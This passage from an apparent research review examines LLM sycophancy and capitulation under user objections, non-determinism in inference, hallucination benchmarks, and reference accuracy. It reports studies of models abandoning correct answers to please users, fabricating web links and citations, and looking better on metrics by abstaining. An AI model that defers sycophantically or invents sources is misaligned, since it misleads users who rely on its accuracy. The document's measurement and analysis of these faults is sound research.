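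Human ratings may still have had an indirect effect, because many of the fine-tuning examples were written by larger models that had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence.

Another study of OLMo 3 seems to contradict these results, but it used quite different tests. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference training raised capitulation from 12% to 32%, whereas Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points on rebuttals. Blank and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly, followed by short objections such as "Are you sure?" Yang and colleagues used open questions in mathematics and medicine, with rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. After fine-tuning, those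 stronger rebuttals already overturned most correct answers, which probably left less room for a further rise. For Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training slightly reduced capitulation.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that such disagreements arise partly because a changed answer depends on two things: how far the user's claim moves the model, and how firmly the model held its answer. They measure firmness as a gap in log-probability:

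gap = ln *p*(model's answer) − ln *p*(suggested answer)

The "push" of a suggestion is the amount by which it shrinks this gap. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.80 and the user's answer 0.10, the gap is about 2.1, and a push of 1 does not change the answer. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, the gap is about 0.25, and the same push does change it. A model can therefore look resistant to users when it is only very confident, which makes it more likely to keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

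Yao and colleagues applied this measure to 13 versions of models from five families and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Base models already defer to a claim placed in the prompt, and they give more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons between pairs of suggestions, the same suggestion had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. This kind of deference comes from pretraining, presumably because expert opinions in ordinary text are often right.

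Models mostly start giving in to users in conversation after pretraining. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models usually kept their correct answers, while every later version gave them up more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness. The change was present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, so the details of a developer's method matter more than whether it uses preference training.

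These studies cover small models, mostly of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues examined only answers that models gave without reasoning first. The studies are good evidence that preference training is not the only source of sycophancy, but they do not show how much each training stage contributes in the leading commercial models.

### Training data with no visible sycophancy

Blank and colleagues found almost no examples in OLMo 3's preference data that would teach a model sycophancy, so a developer trying to reduce sycophancy by removing such examples would have little to remove. Only 11 conversations, or 0.004% of the data, contained a factual correction by the user, and the model gave in to the user in none of them. Preferred replies agreed with the user about as often as rejected ones (5.9% and 6.4%). When only one of the two replies endorsed a user's false premise, that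 reply was the preferred one 10.6% of the time.

The cause seems to be the models that wrote the replies. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model capitulated 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. OLMo 3 was trained with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. This teaches OLMo 3 to resemble the larger model and differ from the smaller one, including in ways that can't be seen in any single reply.

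Blank and colleagues tested this by swapping which model's replies were labelled as preferred. The capitulation rate after training was 35% when the large model's replies were preferred and 0.6% when the small model's were, well below the 12% before preference training. They then trained 15 models on replies from other pairs of models. The log ratio of the capitulation rates of the two models in each pair accounted for 76% of the variation in the results.

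Filtering did not reduce capitulation, even though it removed the 60,000 pairs, out of about 260,000, that a leading detection method ranked as most responsible. The signal was so widely spread across the data that training on any 75,000 or so of the pairs was enough to reproduce the behavior. Blank and colleagues suggest drawing both preferred and rejected replies from a broad pool of models, so that capitulation is about equally common in both groups.

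Supervised fine-tuning on carefully filtered data can also produce sycophancy, according to Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*. The training set in *Inoculate or reflect* shows how this could happen. In it, a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the assistant praises the answer, which is always correct. The examples therefore fit the rule "praise the user's answer" just as well as the rule "praise correct answers". Only a test with wrong answers can show which rule a model has learned, for example one where the user says that the greatest common divisor of 1,260 and 1,140 is 61, when it is 60.

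### Looking for sycophancy inside the model

Researchers have also looked for sycophancy in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They compare the activations for sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies and take the average difference, which they call a direction. If the model uses this direction, adding it to the activations during a reply should make the model more sycophantic, and removing it should make the model less so.

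The results are mixed. Yang and colleagues added such a direction to their three models and had another model score the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The average rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but it barely changed in OLMo 3. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked specifically for a capitulation direction in eight models and found one that met their standard of reliability in only the three largest (7 to 14 billion parameters). Removing it from one of these models cut the rate at which correct answers became wrong from 17.8% to 13.0%. Removing it from another had no detectable effect, and they did not run the test on the third.

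A detector of this kind could warn users, but it has to separate sycophancy from honest agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore includes cases in which a professor makes a true claim and the model rightly agrees. These make up 29% of its examples of candid replies, and a detector that has learned only to spot agreement will misclassify them as sycophantic.

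### When a model should change its mind

Users often have information that a model lacks, so some deference is rational. A historian may have read the archive, and a biologist may know that a sample was contaminated. A model that ignored this information would be less accurate.

*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) counts a model as pandering when its support for a claim follows the user's apparent view "beyond any new evidence the user has supplied". A patient who changes their mind after a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, because the diagnosis is evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly say that a model should not abandon a supported position because the user insists, is upset or has high status, but should revise it when the user provides relevant facts or reasoning. They count it as a failure when a model refuses to agree with a user whose evidence shows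 that they are right.

A harder case is a user who gives no reason but is likely to be right. Here the probability rule known as Bayes' theorem gives a more exact criterion:

odds that the answer is wrong, after the objection = odds before × p(objection if wrong) / p(objection if right)

Suppose a model is 90% sure of its answer, so the odds that it is wrong are 1 to 9. An objection from a specialist who would dispute 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones multiplies those odds by 12, which raises the probability of error from 10% to 57%. An objection from a beginner who would dispute 40% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones raises it to only 13%. Repeating the objection adds almost no evidence, because a person who has objected once will probably do so again whether or not they are right.

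A bare objection is therefore weak evidence unless the model has reason to trust the person's judgement on that question. A claim to be an expert gives it some reason, but the model usually cannot check the claim. To avoid this difficulty, Botas and colleagues chose topics on which users were unlikely to have relevant information that the model lacked, and they screened out prompts that contained new evidence. Under those conditions, a model's stated view should not depend on the user's at all. That standard would be too strict when the user is a researcher discussing their own unpublished data.

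Objections can also lead a model to correct its mistakes. Aamir and Bin Adil found that their smallest Qwen model abandoned 17.9% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected only 3.6% of its wrong ones, while their largest abandoned 15.1% and corrected 22.9%. This doesn't make it a good strategy to object to every answer. If a model that is right 80% of the time had the largest model's rates, doing so would spoil about 12 answers in 100 and correct about 5.

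The odds rule also implies that a firmly held answer should survive objections that would overturn a doubtful one. Several models Yao and colleagues tested failed this requirement. When the user replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest correct answers. The released version of Qwen2.5 gave up nearly all of its least certain answers but only about a quarter of its firmest, so a model that has gone through the usual stages of training can still take some account of how sure it was.

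## Theory and engineering tests: why identical prompts give different answers

A model's confidence in an answer affects both whether it repeats that answer on another run and whether it changes it under pressure from a user. When two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, deliberate random sampling or a tiny rounding error can determine which one is chosen. Answers can also differ because someone has changed the model or its settings between runs.

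*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on variation in AI agents, adds a cause that users easily miss. If a service searches the web or remembers earlier chats, the model may receive different text even when the user types the same question. A researcher can rule this out only by saving the full input and sending it again.

### Sampling on purpose

Programs that sample tokens use a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends entirely on a starting number called the seed. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. The program lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, so the third token covers 0.30 to 0.60. If the generator produces 0.45, the program picks the third token. The same seed will produce 0.45 again, so sampling is repeatable as long as the probabilities stay exactly the same.

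Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how much answers vary under ordinary sampling. They asked open models each multiple-choice question from a general knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures, and called an answer consistent if the model chose the same option at least nine times. The table gives the share of questions with a consistent answer and, in brackets, the share of those answers that were correct.

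| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% (81%) | 25% (93%) | 11% (94%) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% (73%) | 62% (80%) | 50% (86%) |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% (55%) | 49% (65%) | 34% (71%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | 96% (84%) | 91% (87%) | 87% (88%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% (81%) | 96% (82%) | 94% (83%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% (71%) | 98% (71%) | 98% (71%) |

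The three larger models were much steadier. This difference was barely visible in average accuracy. Llama 3 8B Instruct's average accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points between runs, even at the temperature where half its answers were inconsistent. Mixtral was the steadiest model, but 29% of its consistent answers were wrong.

### Rounding and the order of addition

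Temperature zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still change. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different sums for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, and gets 1,000 again after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

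Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example with eight numbers whose true sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

A language model computes many long sums for every token, and the hardware divides this work among many processor cores. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, says that the calculations that produce a token normally contain no step that depends on which core finishes first. It repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. It therefore argues that a common explanation of non-determinism, that the order of addition depends on which core finishes first, is mostly wrong.

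The order of addition depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. When the batch is large, the server can keep every core busy by giving each one complete sums. This would leave some cores idle when the batch is small, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and then combine their subtotals. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The server would produce identical outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but users cannot control what other people send at the same time.

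An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, supports this account. They ran each text through a model twice alone and then in a batch with others. The most probable token was always the same in both solo runs, but batching sometimes changed it. Timing may still matter on some systems, since *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some software libraries use operations whose order depends on timing.

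### How a near-tie changes the rest of the text

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had the model write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth, 11 May 1918. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two groups then continued from different text, and later near-ties split them further. The count of 80 includes harmless differences like this first one, since Queens is part of New York City. When the company replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts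 were identical.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty examined how close the two leading scores must be for batching to change the most probable token. In a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they compared 32,640 token choices made alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. The most probable token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the two leading scores had been less than 0.05 apart, so the first token was at most about 5% more probable than the second. Only 4.3% of all the choices were that close.

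Rare flips add up in a long text. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty cite earlier tests of five models in which 0.3% to 1.3% of token choices flipped. Even at 0.3%, if the choices are treated as independent, a three-token answer has about a 1% chance of changing and a 1,000-token answer about a 95% chance. When a model reasons at length before giving a one-word label, the reasoning is as likely to change as an answer of the same length, although the label may still be the same.

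Rounding also affects models that sample, because it changes the probabilities they sample from. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran ten questions 50 times each on four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, batching them with other questions, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step for as long as the texts agreed. For about 90% of these tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, but for about 1% the variation reached 5%.

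The variation was substantial for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. The reason lies in the conversion from scores to probabilities. If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by a gap *g* in score, its probability is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

and a small change in the gap changes the probability by roughly

change in *p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × change in *g*

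If rounding shifts the gap by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.8 by about 1.6 points, and one of 0.99 by only about 0.1 points. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores themselves varied by similar amounts at every probability level.

The size of these variations was also similar across the four models, four types of processor, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that some models are less repeatable because they have more near-ties or produce longer answers, rather than because their arithmetic is noisier. They used a single processor at a time, whereas large commercial models run on many, which may introduce further variation. They also found that larger batches increased the variation, but Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no difference between batches of 2 and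 64.

A quick test of repeatability can miss non-determinism if it tries too few input lengths or batch sizes. For one small model on one type of processor, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed nothing with a 512-token input. With a 384-token input, batches of 8 and 16 altered the gap between the leading scores at more than half of the steps, but a batch of 32 altered it at none.

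### What repeatable arithmetic costs

Adding in a fixed order is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The standard software took 26 seconds, a first deterministic version took 55, and a second with one improved component took 42. The company had made little effort to optimise the deterministic software.

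Others have since built on this work. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for running open models. According to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), such modes reduce a server's throughput by roughly a third. A research group with its own hardware can usually accept that loss for a final analysis, but a company serving millions of users has an obvious reason not to use such a mode for every request.

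Guaranteeing repeatability only where someone needs it reduces the overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes LLM-42, a system that generates text at full speed, checks it against a repeatable calculation, and goes back to correct any difference. The overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that ask for the guarantee. Another system, MarginGate, rechecks only the near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report that it rechecked about 19% of the tokens from one 8-billion-parameter model.

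Storing numbers more precisely also helps. In another comparison of 32,640 token choices by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, batching flipped 320 choices in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. It flipped 45 in a more precise 16-bit format and none in a 32-bit format, which needs about twice the memory and computation. They also trained models to avoid near-ties. This reduced flips by 35% and the share of diverging texts from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Such training makes a model more decisive whether or not its preferred token is right.

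### What users of hosted models can control

Someone who runs an open model can fix the seed, the software, the number format and the batch size. Users of hosted models have far less control. Didenko and colleagues write that hosted services currently offer no guarantee of determinism. Cohere, a model provider, comes close to offering one. It states in its documentation that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that "under-the-hood updates to the model may invalidate the seed".

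Many of the newest models no longer accept a temperature setting. In August 2026, Anthropic removed it and two related sampling settings from its Python software. OpenAI still allows for it on models whose reasoning users can switch off, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A researcher who wants the setting may therefore have to use a weaker model or one that does not reason before answering.

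The same restriction covers the settings that return token probabilities. Fu and colleagues hoped researchers could estimate a model's repeatability from the probabilities in a single run, but GPT-6 Astra does not provide them, so researchers have to repeat the task and compare the results.

Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, did this with GPT-5, which has no temperature setting either. They asked it for 258 small examples to test rules such as "only students can be enrolled in courses", and ran the task three times. Between 246 and 251 of the examples were valid in each run, and for 33 of the 43 rules the number of valid examples was the same every time. The model also made the same mistake in all three runs, taking a professor's "colleagues" to mean all other professors rather than those who taught a course together. Three runs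 are few, but they were enough to show that the overall success rate was stable and that a misreading could recur.

Software can also ignore a temperature setting without warning. Until May 2026, software from Agno, a company whose tools connect programs to language models, treated a temperature of zero for Claude models as if the user had set no temperature. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that requests then ran at the default, near 1.0. A researcher using the software could have reported a temperature of zero in good faith for data sampled at close to the maximum. It is safer to reject the setting outright, as the newest Claude models do.

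Model names need the same care. OpenAI lists both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23", and a researcher who uses the dated name can at least report which version produced the data. The only listed snapshot of GPT-6 Astra is undated, so the best available substitute is the date of each run.

Researchers can miss a change that affects their results even when the developer has announced it. Claude models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request without this setting now runs at medium effort, whereas Claude Opus 5 ran it at high. If a researcher changes only the model's name in such a request, any difference in the results could come from the model or from the effort level. Setting the level explicitly only partly solves this, because the new model tends to reason more than the old one at the same level.

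Some replications may still be possible after a model is retired. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Opus 4.1 from general use in August 2026, it allowed researchers to apply for continued access.

### Does temperature zero make a measurement better?

Setting the temperature to zero removes the largest source of random variation, so researchers can compare two prompts more easily, and others can trace an error by rerunning the same step. But repeatable output can still be wrong, and a fixed answer can hide how uncertain the model was.

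Suppose a model judges one online comment to be hostile with a probability of 0.99 and another with a probability of 0.55. At temperature zero, it will label both as hostile on nearly every run. With ten samples at temperature 1, the first comment would almost always get the same label, but the second would be labelled not hostile about four or five times, which would show the researcher that it needed a human reader.

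Didenko and colleagues report Miller's statistical version of this argument, which warns that lowering the temperature can bias an estimate or make it less precise. In Miller's example of true-or-false questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These figures fit a model whose chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Averaging many samples recovers the chance for each question, and these chances have a variance of 1/12. Temperature 0 turns every chance below one half into 0 and every chance above it into 1, which gives a variance of 1/4. The researcher would then need three times as many questions to estimate the model's average accuracy with the same precision.

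This advantage depends on repeating each question. With *k* samples per question, the variance is

1/12 + 1/(6*k*)

This is 1/4 for a single sample, the same as at temperature zero, and 1/10 for ten samples. Someone who runs each question only once therefore gains no precision by sampling in this example.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. Miller's other figures, 2/3 and 3/4, fit a model whose chance of being right is high on more questions than it is low. That chance averages 2/3, so people using the model with sampling would get right answers 67% of the time. But the right answer is the more probable one on 3/4 of the questions, so a test at temperature zero would score the model at 75%. The better figure is the one that matches how people will use the model. Most services sample, and many of the newest models allow nothing else, so results at temperature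 zero may describe a system that few people use.

*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and opposes deterministic inference in general. According to Didenko and colleagues' summary, it argues that a single deterministic answer underestimates what a model can do and hides both fragility and rare behaviour. The concern about rare behaviour is the hardest to dismiss, because if a model gives a harmful reply once in 200 samples, a test that always takes the most likely token will probably never find it.

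Results from Pinhanez and colleagues give some support to the idea that variation is informative. As they raised the temperature, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered fewer questions consistently, but the share of those consistent answers that were correct rose from 73% to 86%. The higher temperature made some of the model's guesses vary, which separated them from its more stable answers. The same method did not work for Mixtral, whose wrong answers were as consistent as its correct ones.

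Repeating the same prompt also soon adds little. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised a standard measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. After the first few runs, a researcher will often learn more by spending the same money on testing different wordings.

Researchers who run their own models can sample repeatedly and still make their results reproducible. If they draw ten samples with ten recorded seeds, using software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, anyone with the same setup can reproduce all ten. With a hosted model, the closest equivalent is to save every output, so that others can repeat the analysis even if they cannot regenerate the data.

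## Controlled tests of factual accuracy and references

In September 2026, published hallucination rates for GPT-6 Astra ranged from 2%, reported by its maker, OpenAI, to 51%, reported by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The two companies used different questions. Testers can also divide the number of wrong answers either by all the questions or only by those the model failed to answer correctly, and this choice alone can make the rate several times higher or lower.

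### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to penalise the guessing that most tests reward. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health, and the humanities and social sciences. In October 2026 the company introduced v1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Each model gets each question once and must answer from memory, without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

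The company sorts answers into correct, incorrect, partly correct and not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three scores:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly.
- The hallucination rate is incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).
- The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100.

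The hallucination rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, which may be a small part of the whole test.

GPT-6 Astra shows the difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% on the original version of the test, with the model set to its maximum reasoning effort. At the next two effort levels down, Artificial Analysis listed net scores of 43 and 44. If *a* is the accuracy and *h* the hallucination rate, the net score divided by 100 equals *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), and so

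*a* = (net score/100 + *h*) / (1 + *h*)

Assuming the net score was also about 43 at maximum effort, the accuracy is (0.43 + 0.51)/1.51, or 62%. The model gave wrong answers to 51% of the remaining 38%, which is 19% of all questions.

The same calculation works for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an accuracy four points lower and a hallucination rate of 92%. For Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest net score on v1.1, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy of 79% minus the net score of 67, or 12%.

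| Model | Test version | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | original | 58% | 39% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 62% | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

OpenAI's newer model answered slightly more questions correctly than the older one, but most of its improvement came from abstaining. Claude Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra, on a harder set of questions, but has a higher hallucination rate. This is because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly, including abstentions, and Claude Fable 5.2 had fewer such questions. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20 has a rate of 50%. If a later version correctly answers ten of the questions on which it had abstained, the rate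 rises to 67%, even though it makes no new mistakes.

A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer questions as well as by knowing the answers. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on v1.1, at 4%, so at most 4% of its answers can be wrong. But its net score is not among the top three, the lowest of which is 64, so it answered no more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. Someone who can easily look up a missing fact may prefer it to Claude Fable 5.2, which knows more but gives wrong answers more often. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, behind another Gemini 4 model. On the original version, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, presumably because it declined to answer most of the questions.

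Models have improved quickly on this test. At its launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and that the best net scores were only slightly above zero. Training on the published questions probably explains little of the gain, because across 86 models, net scores were on average 0.2 points lower on those questions than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis also includes the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models, at half the weight of accuracy, which is a partial step towards the scoring change that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

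### OpenAI's figure for the same model

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave results from an "internal hallucination benchmark". Forlini's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026), used archived copies of the page to track changes to the figures. Early on the afternoon of 3 September, the figures were 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. they had changed to 2% and 9.4%. OpenAI had restored the original figures by the following evening.

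OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run, and that it had made its changes to get the best estimate. An engineer who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI said such late changes were not unusual. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected that the model's system card, the technical report published with it, does not even give the number of questions.

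Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can judge the explanation. If the test had 1,000 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain a fall to 2%. With 200 questions, the margin would be about 2.8 points, and chance could easily explain the fall. The change also lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate relative to its predecessor's, from about a third in the first pair of figures to about a fifth in the second.

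The figures of 4.2% and 51% need not conflict. The share of all answers that are wrong is (1 − *a*) × *h*. If GPT-6 Astra gives wrong answers to 51% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, it would be wrong on 4.2% of a test where it failed to answer about 8% correctly. On AA-Omniscience, that share was 38%. This is only one possible explanation, because OpenAI does not say how it chose its questions or what the 4.2% is a percentage of. GPT-6 Astra consistently hallucinated far less than GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests.

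Neither figure describes the model as most people use it. The default effort level is medium, but OpenAI states that its scores are the best the model achieved at any effort level, and Artificial Analysis measured its 51% at maximum effort. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. It has since released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Other tests use "hallucination" for different faults. OpenAI's "capability-hallucination" evaluation counts a model's misleading claims about its own abilities. A legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey, a legal software company, counts statements that contradict the case documents, attribute to them something they do not contain, or have no basis in them. One model lists suspected hallucinations and a second tries to dismiss each one. If any serious one remains, it cancels the score for the whole task. This benchmark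 is closer than a quiz to what a historian needs from a summary of archive documents, but it does not check citations to case law, so it would miss an invented judgment.

### Three ways for a reference to be wrong

Early tests mostly measured how often models fabricated references. Rao and Callison-Burch report that Walters and Wilder, in 2023, found fabrication rates of 18% to 55% in literature reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across earlier studies, Rao and Callison-Burch put the range at 14% to 95%, partly because researchers asked for references in different ways and defined hallucination differently. Most of these studies also tested models without web search, so they are poor guides to current services.

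Newer tests let models search, and they measure different faults. The cited work may not exist, its details may be wrong, or it may not support the claim.

The closest recent evidence on the first fault concerns web links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten commercial systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. If a link did not load, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as hallucinated unless the archive had a copy, which they took to mean that the page had gone offline.

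Between 5% and 18% of links did not load, and 3% to 13% were hallucinated by this definition. The archive is incomplete, so some of the links counted as hallucinated may have led to real pages that it never saved. None of the dead links from four OpenAI models had an archived copy, which suggests that these models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked.

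Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents hallucinate links more often than ordinary models with search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. This difference depends heavily on Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary models. Google's agent also gave the most links per question, 113, so a long list of sources was not a sign of quality.

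The share of links that did not load also varied by subject. In a second test, with 168,021 links from three models, it ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine.

The best evidence on the second fault, wrong details, comes from an experiment by Rao and Callison-Burch. They gave three models with search the title and first author of each of 931 real papers from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Because every paper was real, the test cannot measure how often models invent papers. The table gives the percentage of details that were correct and, in brackets, the percentage of references with no errors.

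| Model | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 (60.3) | 81.4 (42.7) | 56.9 (23.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4 (68.2) | 77.8 (49.0) | 54.7 (28.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 (64.1) | 86.8 (49.6) | 83.4 (39.3) |

The three models were almost equally accurate on famous papers, but on recent ones Gemini 3 Flash got more than 80% of the details right and the other two got little more than half. All three searched for nearly every recent paper, so having a search tool was clearly not enough to ensure accuracy.

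Of the 1,372 references with an error, 65% had only one or two wrong details, and only 14 had clearly taken several details from a different paper. Some errors were trivial, such as a difference in how a title was formatted, so not every reference with an error would mislead a reader. However, the scoring was lenient on authors. It counted them as correct if the first author's surname matched, and the prompt had already supplied that name. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to match, accuracy on authors fell from 91% to 80%.

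Checking the author, year and journal will usually reveal that a model has described the wrong paper, because these details tend to be wrong together. But it will not catch the most common errors, which are in issue numbers, DOIs (a paper's permanent identifier) and page numbers. Across all papers, the models gave the correct issue number 72% of the time and the correct DOI 75.5% of the time. For recent papers, only 41% of page numbers were correct.

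Neither experiment measured the third fault. A working link to a real paper passed the link test even if the paper contradicted the sentence that cited it, and the reference test involved no claims. The published rates therefore do not estimate how often a citation is misleading.

### What retrieval and checking tools fix

In the results above, models with search often copy inaccurately or rely on memory. A separate check with a program that does not generate text removes many of the remaining errors.

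Rao and colleagues built such a program for links. It tests whether an address works and looks for an archived copy, and the model can replace any link that fails. On 435 questions, the share of final links that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are a little too favourable, because the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocks automated visitors or charges for access. A separate breakdown also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links as probably hallucinated.

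The model has to act on what the program reports. In a preliminary trial with a much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of links were still dead at the end. The model ran the check but then proposed the same failed addresses again, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction.

For references, Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a program that fetches the publisher's record of a paper, and tested two ways of using it. In the first, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for the paper, found its identifier and called the program themselves. The share of fully correct references rose by 23 points to 69.2% for GPT-5 and by 17 points to 70.4% for Claude, but 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong. In the second, each model wrote its reference, then received the publisher's record and revised the reference against it. This method raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3% across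 all three models, and only 0.8% of the correct details became wrong.

Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the better result to separating the search from the revision, but the second method probably also benefited from how they looked up the papers. They used each paper's known web address or DOI, which a user may not have. In the first method, the model had to find the paper. They also used the same program to build much of the answer key, which favours any method that relies on it. The first method's results are probably the better guide for a researcher who starts with only a title.

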